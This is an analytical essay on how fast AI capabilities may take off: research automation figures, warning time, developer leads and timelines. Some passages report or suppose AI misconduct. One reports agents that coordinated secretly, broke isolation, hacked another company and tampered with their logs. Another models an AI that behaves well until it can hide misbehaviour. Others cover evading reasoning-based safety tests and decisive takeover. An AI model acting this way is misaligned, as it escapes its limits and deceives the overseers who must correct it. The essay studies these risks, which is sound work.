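All these figures treat research as one activity. Anthropic rated each of its 378 research categories, but only the totals are public. By these ratings, the share of the work that AI did with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

Going from 1 to 26 percent in five months is very fast. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the writer Benjamin Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and will plausibly be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. A straight line through the two totals gives much the same date, since 5 points a month would cover the remaining 74 points in about fifteen months. But this holds only if the last tasks are no harder than the first, which a gradualist would dispute.

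Even with unlimited AI labour, the current automated share of 26 percent of tasks would let research reach only about 2.2 times the human level, according to Tadepalli's formula for the limit that human tasks place on research. If tasks can't substitute for each other at all, the limit is 1.35 times. Anthropic's research could exceed these limits because AI also helps people with the other 74 percent of tasks. An acceleration much larger than METR's estimate would need a lot of that help, or a larger automated share.

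In September 2026, OpenAI said it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern". Its November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, covers tasks that researchers give to agents. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI estimates that agents completed 46 percent unaided in October, up from 23 percent in March.

Agents' success rates differ greatly between kinds of work, which a single average would hide. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. These estimates are OpenAI's own, and they don't represent all of the company's research because researchers chose which tasks to hand over. That choice could also make progress look slower than it is, because people give harder work to agents that have done well.

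The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. Nathan Lambert had doubted that companies would give much of their computing power to automated research. OpenAI evidently thinks the spending is worthwhile, though these figures don't show that it is.

Neither company assigned people to use AI at random, so it is hard to tell how much of their progress came from the tools. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a small pilot that randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of their own working time to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

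This compares two AI models rather than AI with no AI, so the total benefit of Fable 5 is probably larger. But making a script faster is close to an ideal task for AI, because a timer immediately shows whether a change worked. The same improvement in models might help much less with deciding what to research next.

### Weakness in open-ended work

METR's time horizons, which had been doubling about every four months, have the same limitation. In November 2026, METR updated its measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adding much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, says some abilities are still improving exponentially but models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgement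 than at coding.

In one of the new tasks, models had to design tests of AI systems, which is METR's own line of work. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. There are few tasks of this kind so far, and the opinions of one organisation's staff are an imprecise measure. But designing good tests is an important part of AI research, and it is closely related to making the reliable graders that developers need to teach models other skills.

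OpenAI's figures suggest that agents have shorter time horizons on a company's real work than on test tasks. On work that takes a person two to four hours, agents at OpenAI still fell slightly short of the 50 percent success rate that defines a time horizon.

Epoch AI tested models on its own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) and graded the results by hand. None of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent of that standard and Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, though the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of test scores. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

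Whether a score of 82 percent is good enough depends on what is missing. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. A model that can't tell which draft is better will have trouble improving without help, even if a person can correct a weak draft in an hour. In a study from August 2026, machine-learning papers by AI agents also were not accepted.

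Epoch mostly studies AI rather than building it, so models might do better at an AI developer, where more results are easy to check. Consistent with this, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2, the strongest Claude model, a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. According to Bot Mutiny, METR said in its assessment of Anthropic that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training. Anthropic researchers did describe "signs of life", which suggested that such contributions could come soon.

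This is roughly what we would expect on the many-skills picture. AI has taken over some research tasks almost entirely and is still poor at others, and nobody has reported a single advance that made it good at all of them. Progress at Anthropic seems to have sped up anyway. AI didn't have to be good at choosing research directions for this to happen, because people could do that while AI wrote the code and ran more of their experiments.

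### Will the acceleration continue?

METR's main analysis compares one rate of progress before October 2025 with a faster one afterwards, so it does not show that the rate is still rising. If Anthropic stayed at twice its old pace, a transition that would have taken six years would take three.

Cotra thinks the pace may well keep rising. Research keeps getting harder, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace, but better models should provide that help. If the acceleration compounds, superintelligence would arrive within a year on what Cotra calls a naive extrapolation. The extrapolation rests on about a year of data from one company, and its starting point could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. It also depends on whether better AI increases research output faster than research gets harder, which the published test scores can't show.

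The most relevant information would be about bottlenecks. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR identified nothing obvious that would stop progress from speeding up further in the coming year. That is significant because METR saw internal data on training and interviewed people likely to notice bottlenecks. But Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks and the forecasts, so outsiders can't tell, for example, whether METR found plenty of spare computing power for experiments or expected Anthropic to buy more.

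The public evidence indicates that AI is automating research unevenly, task by task, and that at least one leading developer is probably progressing faster as a result. It doesn't establish that the speedup will sustain itself. Gradualists can still argue that it will fade when the remaining work is mostly judgement, but they can no longer assume that AI must become good at judgement before it speeds up research.

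## What does piecemeal progress imply about warning time and leading developers?

If AI gains its skills bit by bit, some systems will be able to do part of something dangerous before any system can do all of it. But piecemeal progress alone doesn't imply that the world will get a warning and have time to act on it, as many gradualists conclude. Nor does it imply that no developer will get far ahead of the rest or that superhuman AI is a long way off, which gradualists also tend to expect. Any of these predictions could still be true.

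### How long a warning lasts

Suppose that, at today's pace, it takes two years to get from an AI that can help a skilled hacker to one that can carry out a whole attack by itself. People who see the first system as soon as it is built then have two years to prepare for the second, or about ten weeks if progress is ten times faster. If the developer also uses each new system internally for three months before releasing it, then at the faster pace outsiders see the first system about eighteen days after the developer has built the second. The public gets no warning of the second system, even though progress went through every intermediate step.

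The delay before release is realistic. Chan and colleagues point out that developers use their systems for AI research before anyone else gets them, so a large part of that research could become automated without outsiders noticing. Existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover this internal use or don't specify what developers have to report. Ten weeks' warning might be enough for a government to activate an existing plan, but it wouldn't be enough to write a new one. Chan and colleagues argue that governments must prepare in advance because some legal and physical safeguards take years to establish.

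Cybersecurity gave a real example in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find security flaws and build working attacks on them without help, and at first gave it only to trusted defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a post for Anthropic, reports that the defenders used this head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months after the announcement, GLM-5.3, an open model with similar abilities from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, was available to everyone. Because anybody can download its weights, Zhipu can't withdraw it or control who uses it.

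This is the sort of warning that gradualists expect, and people acted on it, but it wasn't long enough to fix everything. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October as the moment when the cyber risks of AI started to materialise. Incident responders were strained, though Lambert thought this looked like the system working. October might well have been worse without the five months of warning, which the world had partly because Anthropic chose to announce the model and restrict it.

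Even after a flaw is found, a fix takes time to reach users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test in which GLM-5.3 studied security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. It turned them into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Defenders therefore have to deliver fixes quickly as well as find flaws.

### Surprises from smooth progress

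Yudkowsky accepts that every powerful system will have precursors, but doubts that they will matter much. In a written exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discuss the example of the first nuclear reactor. It had a precursor that could almost sustain a chain reaction, but that precursor existed only an hour earlier. Yudkowsky thinks that people looking back after a fast takeoff will always be able to find earlier systems that pointed towards it. Those systems may have had almost no effect, even with nearly all of the technology in place.

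Christiano expects weaker AI to have large effects before the most powerful systems arrive, because developers are trying to make something useful and will build and sell slightly worse versions first. The many-skills picture seems to support this, since a developer can sell an AI that drafts leases before it has one that can run a law firm.

Many tasks need a lot of skills at once. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a simulated attack on a company network that has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. If an AI must get every step right and succeeds at each one 90 percent of the time, it completes the whole attack about 3 percent of the time. If its success rate on each step rises to 98 percent, it completes the attack about 52 percent of the time. A modest improvement on single steps can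 therefore look like a sudden danger to someone who counts only completed attacks.

Whether smooth progress surprises people depends partly on what they measure. AISI records how many steps each model completes, which should give earlier warning than waiting for a model to complete the whole attack. This supports the gradualist view, provided that someone has identified the right component skills and is testing for them.

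People may also see a danger coming and still respond slowly. Yudkowsky's example is Covid, which arrived in fairly predictable waves, but governments let regulators work at their usual pace, and rich countries didn't rush to build more vaccine factories once they had most of their own doses. People could respond just as slowly to AI, even if its progress toward dangerous capabilities were smooth and well measured.

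### Abrupt change in other occupations

People in other fields would get much less warning than AI researchers. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* predicts that change will be more abrupt in other work because developers concentrate on AI research. Its author, Daniel Paleka, reasons that so much effort goes into AI research that any delay in automating it reflects a real difficulty, while a delay in other jobs may only mean that nobody has tried very hard. Paleka expects a year or two in which public models could do far more in these other fields than developers have trained or prompted them to do.

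Suppose an AI researcher's job and a teacher's job each consist of 100 skills. AI gains five of the researcher's skills a month and has them all after 20 months. Meanwhile, it gains only one of the teacher's skills a month. Developers then turn to teaching, and AI gains the other 80 skills in four months. At month 20, a teacher who extrapolated from the pace so far would have expected those 80 skills to take more than six years.

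Paleka thinks people's impressions of AI progress depend on how closely their work resembles an AI researcher's. If so, a teacher who has noticed little improvement has some evidence about developers' priorities but little about the speed of takeoff.

The argument depends on developers continuing to neglect other work, but they neglect it only in part. They need revenue, which Paleka allows for, and in early 2026 companies were already building developers practice tasks in Excel and copies of Slack. Abrupt change therefore seems most likely in work that earns developers little at first, such as teaching or writing fiction. Some of that work may take years of feedback to learn, in which case it would change slowly however much effort developers made.

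Cotra's *Not all short timelines are created equal* describes a similar difference between AI companies and everybody else. In its fast takeoff, AI improves itself for months while batteries, materials and spacecraft hardly change. Superhuman AI then produces technology within months, or even days, that people would have needed centuries to develop. In the slower version, AI can't accelerate its own progress much until machines also automate the physical production of chips and everything else it needs, so people would see unusual factories before they saw the most powerful AI. Anyone waiting for visible changes in the physical world as a warning is assuming that the slower version is right.

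### What weaker systems can teach about safety

Piecemeal progress gives researchers a long series of partly capable systems to study. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 incident involving roughly 1,200 AI agents at OpenAI. The agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another, but they coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Developers learned that the agents' isolation was too weak while the agents weren't capable enough to do much worse.

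Some gradualists go further and want to use each generation of AI to make the next one safe. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a 2023 essay, sets out the reasoning. ("AGI" means artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can.) Evaluating safety research is easier than doing it, so people can check the work of an AI assistant that isn't dangerous itself. That assistant helps build a slightly better one, which is also safe, and so on. The method needs small steps, because after a large jump the old assistant would have to supervise a system far more capable than itself.

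Small steps aren't enough, though, if the AI's incentives change suddenly. Yudkowsky compares an AI that can hide from its operators 95 percent of what its actions mean with one that can hide everything. The first AI has a reason to behave well and wait.

Suppose an AI with a harmful goal gains 1 point if it misbehaves undetected and loses 20 if people catch it. With a 10 percent chance of getting caught, it expects to lose 1.1 points by misbehaving. With a 5 percent chance, it expects to lose 0.05, so it still behaves. With a 4 percent chance, it expects to gain 0.16, so it misbehaves. Its ability to hide improves smoothly, but it behaves perfectly until the last small step. Researchers who studied only the earlier versions would have good evidence for the false conclusion that their training had worked.

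This doesn't show that real systems have harmful goals or make such calculations, and the agents at OpenAI evidently misbehaved without being able to hide it. Such incidents are useful because they happen before AI gets good at concealment. But good behaviour by a weak system is poor evidence about a strong one if the weak system would have behaved well whether or not it had harmful goals.

If AI skills arrive separately, so can the ones that defeat a safety test. For example, a test that relies on reading a model's reasoning works until the model learns to leave things out. Researchers would need to know which skills an AI must lack for each safety method to work, and check every new system for them.

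Chan and colleagues say that recent generations of AI have become harder to oversee, and that nobody has yet found a reliable way to use AI systems to oversee other AI systems. A commenter on the 2023 essay doubted that people could keep evaluating safety research once AI became smarter than they were. More time with intermediate systems would help with both problems, but how much time there will be depends on the speed of takeoff.

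### What a three-month lead is worth

If AI competence takes thousands of improvements, a developer that misses one loses very little. A single discovery is therefore less likely to decide a race, as Hanson argued against the idea that one project could outrun the world economy. But a developer can also get ahead by being a little early with every improvement.

Suppose the leading developer is three months ahead of its closest rival and both are progressing at today's pace. The leader's AI then gets good enough to make its research ten times as fast, and the rival reaches the same point three months later. In those three months, the leader makes as much progress as it would in thirty months at today's pace. Both developers then move at the same speed, so that gap in what their AIs can do persists, even though the rival is still only three months behind. Even at the doubled pace that METR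 estimated for Anthropic, a three-month lead would equal six months of progress at the earlier pace.

AI systems can improve a lot in thirty months. According to Chan and colleagues, the best systems in 2023 could complete only research tasks that take seconds, and by 2026 they could complete tasks that take experts hours to days.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, used a similar idea to argue that continuous progress could still let one project take over the world. A "decisive strategic advantage" is a lead big enough to make this possible, whether or not anyone uses it. Many people thought that a continuous takeoff ruled it out, because there would always be other projects that were only slightly weaker and could unite against the leader. Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's description of the future as the Industrial Revolution run 10 to 100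 times faster, and argued as follows:

1. Several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have defeated the entire world of thirty years earlier. A single warship of a new type could sometimes beat a whole fleet of the old type.
2. If progress is 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of between about four months and three years could be equally decisive.
3. A project can build such a lead by keeping its own discoveries secret while using everyone else's public ones. It doesn't have to discover more than the rest of the world combined.
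4. Leaks and spying won't become 10 to 100 times as fast, because they still depend on people and institutions. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to make its first atomic bomb.

Kokotajlo put the chance that some project could get this kind of advantage at 30 percent or more, assuming a takeoff of that speed. In his illustration, the leader starts a year ahead, but leaks and sales cut the lead to six months. He equates those six months with a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution, but at 10 to 100 times the speed, six months equals only 5 to 50 years. A thirty-year lead would require progress at least 60 times as fast, which is well above the bottom of his range.

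### Kokotajlo's correction

Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If everyone innovates ten times as fast, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay a year ahead.

Kokotajlo compares two projects that keep everything secret to identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car is always three seconds behind. Having most ideas public is like having a strong wind push both cars, so that the distance grows only slightly and the gap in seconds shrinks greatly.

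We can add this to the three-month example. Suppose that part of each developer's progress comes from its own secret work and the rest from public work that both can use at once. Public work becomes ten times as fast for both at the same moment. A developer's secret work speeds up tenfold only when its AI reaches the level that the leader's had at that moment. The lead then settles at these values:

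| Share of progress that is secret | Lead, in progress at today's pace | Lead on the calendar |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30 months | 3 months |
| 90% | 16 months | 48 days |
| 50% | 5.5 months | 17 days |
| 10% | 3.3 months | 10 days |
| None | 3 months | 9 days |

A thirty-month lead therefore requires almost complete secrecy. If just a tenth of the progress is public, the lead is about half as long, because the rival can use fast public progress to reach the point where its own research accelerates.

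Kokotajlo stood by the rest of his argument, including the claim that a short lead could be decisive in a fast takeoff. One commenter thought secrecy might get easier, since AI research could speed up much more than spying does. Kokotajlo agreed this would matter but wasn't sure it would be enough to offset the mistake.

How much a lead matters also depends on what people can do with it. Chan and colleagues suggest that a state could turn a modest lead into a decisive one in cyberspace, where attacks need little new equipment. Cotra says that a six-month lead in AI would probably be decisive if it became a lead of centuries in weapons technology. That would require AI to speed up physical engineering enormously, and the need for factories and experiments could prevent this even if AI research accelerated.

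### How quickly do rivals catch up?

Imitation is easiest to measure in open models, because their release dates and test scores are public. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that since January the best open models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's service. Its estimate in October 2025 was about three months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) made a similar comparison on December 3 by finding when a closed model had first reached each open model's score. The best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

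For cybersecurity, AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the figure for October.

| Date | Subject | Source | Lag of the best open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General ability | Epoch AI | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | General ability | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| July 2026 | Cybersecurity | AISI | 4 to 7 months |
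| October 2026 | Cybersecurity | Barry | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | General ability | Raschka | 3 months |

Public tests may make imitators look closer to the leaders than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 tests and found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Lambert's *What comes next with open models* estimates a lag of 6 to 18 months and describes it as remarkably stable given open developers' much smaller budgets.

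These figures are evidence against one developer soon being years ahead, but the gap in capability may still be growing. The lag in general ability was about the same in late 2026 as a year earlier, though this comparison is rough because Epoch AI and Raschka used different indexes. If the leaders have sped up since then, a three-month lag now represents more progress than it did a year earlier. The top row of the table on secrecy shows the same effect, with imitators following after a fixed delay.

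The same uncertainty affects defenders. If imitators stay five months behind while progress becomes ten times as fast, defenders still get five months, but must prepare for as much change as now happens in fifty months. If imitators instead stay the same amount of progress behind, defenders get about two weeks.

The leading companies are closer to one another than open models are to them. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch's index, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1 just behind them (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A company that happened to find a better method would have at least two strong rivals looking for it too.

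Shared suppliers also limit leads, because when several developers buy from the same few chipmakers, a better chip helps all of them at about the same time. This narrows gaps between American companies more than gaps between countries. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. A rival that has the weights of a strong model also needs enough chips to run millions of copies of it, so if AI labour drives the takeoff, the rival could match the leader's model and still fall behind.

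These comparisons all exclude private models, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have used them to reach the same scores earlier. In his 2019 scenario, Kokotajlo expected the leading companies to "go quiet" early in a takeoff and hoard their innovations. If they did, the lag between public models could stay at three months while the true gap grew.

### Does gradual progress bring powerful AI sooner?

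*For every choice of AGI difficulty, conditioning on gradual take-off implies shorter timelines* argues that gradual progress means a shorter wait for superhuman AI, although gradualists often expect a long one. Part of the reason is Raemon's point that gradual progress lets AI help with research early. Useful AI also attracts money and frees people from other jobs to work on AI.

Suppose superhuman AI needs twenty years of research at today's pace. If help from AI doubles the pace after every five years' worth of research, the same work takes 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + 0.625 years, or a little under nine and a half.

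Commenters on the essay pointed out that the result depends on what we hold fixed. The example fixes the total amount of research. When one commenter fixed the date on which AI gets halfway to the goal, the gradual path took longer, because the sudden one covers the second half almost at once. Another noted that early usefulness won't bring AI sooner if developers already have all the money and people they can use effectively.

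For someone forecasting in late 2026, the commenter's comparison seems more relevant. Useful AI already exists, so the help it has given research so far is the same whether the remaining progress is gradual or sudden. Learning that it will be gradual should make us expect superhuman AI somewhat later than if we had learned that a sudden jump was close, but the wait could still be short.

Some people also argue that we should prefer powerful AI to arrive early if it arrives gradually. OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that many people at the company thought the safest combination was a short wait followed by a slow takeoff. The 2023 essay on short timelines tries to make the best case for this, though its two authors weren't fully convinced. They agree that a long wait followed by a slow takeoff would be better still, but they give reasons to think that waiting makes a slow takeoff less likely. In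 2023 there were only a handful of leading developers, all Western and most concerned about safety, so they might be able to agree to slow down later. Waiting could also let unused computing power build up, allowing a sudden jump when someone used it.

The case also relies on time during takeoff being worth more than time before it, because researchers can then study powerful systems directly. One commenter guessed that a pause might gain six months now but lose three months later. By that estimate, the pause is a mistake if a later month is worth more than twice as much as a present one. Another commenter thought a later month was worth ten times as much for safety research.

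A commenter objected that companies can't simply choose a slow takeoff. They can make AI arrive sooner, but how fast it improves after that depends mostly on the technology. If takeoff will be fast anyway, building AI sooner only leaves less time to prepare.

Some of the other premises are weaker now. The best Chinese open model is about three months behind the leading American companies, so an agreement among Western developers would cover less of the field. Hurrying to avoid a build-up of computing power also makes less sense while companies are adding it so quickly. Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

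Kokotajlo now favours delay. Lawfare reports that in *AI 2040*, a policy roadmap he co-wrote, the United States and China are very open with each other about AI research so that neither feels it has to race. Chan and colleagues likewise suggest that governments consider limiting how much AI capabilities may increase within a given period. Such a limit would lengthen the takeoff directly, without anyone having to hurry now in the hope of more time later.

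### Premises behind the practical conclusions

| Conclusion | Extra premise needed | Evidence on the premise |
|---|---|---|
| There will be time to respond to warnings | Partly capable systems last long enough, and outsiders see them | Mixed. Defenders had about five months in the 2026 cybersecurity case, but developers use new systems internally first |
| Most workers will see change coming | AI improves at similar rates in different occupations | Weak. Developers concentrate on AI research, though they also train models for office work |
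| Lessons from weaker systems will keep later ones safe | Later systems don't gain skills or incentives that defeat the old safety methods | Doubtful. Recent systems are harder to oversee |
| No developer will get a decisive lead | Rivals copy or share most progress quickly | Fairly good for public models, where open models are usually several months behind. Unknown for private ones |
| Superhuman AI is a long way off | The remaining research is large compared with the pace, even with AI's help | Uncertain. At least one leading developer has probably sped up |
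| An early, gradual path is safer than a later one | Hurrying makes takeoff slower, and people use the extra time well | Little direct evidence. Leading developers are no longer all Western |
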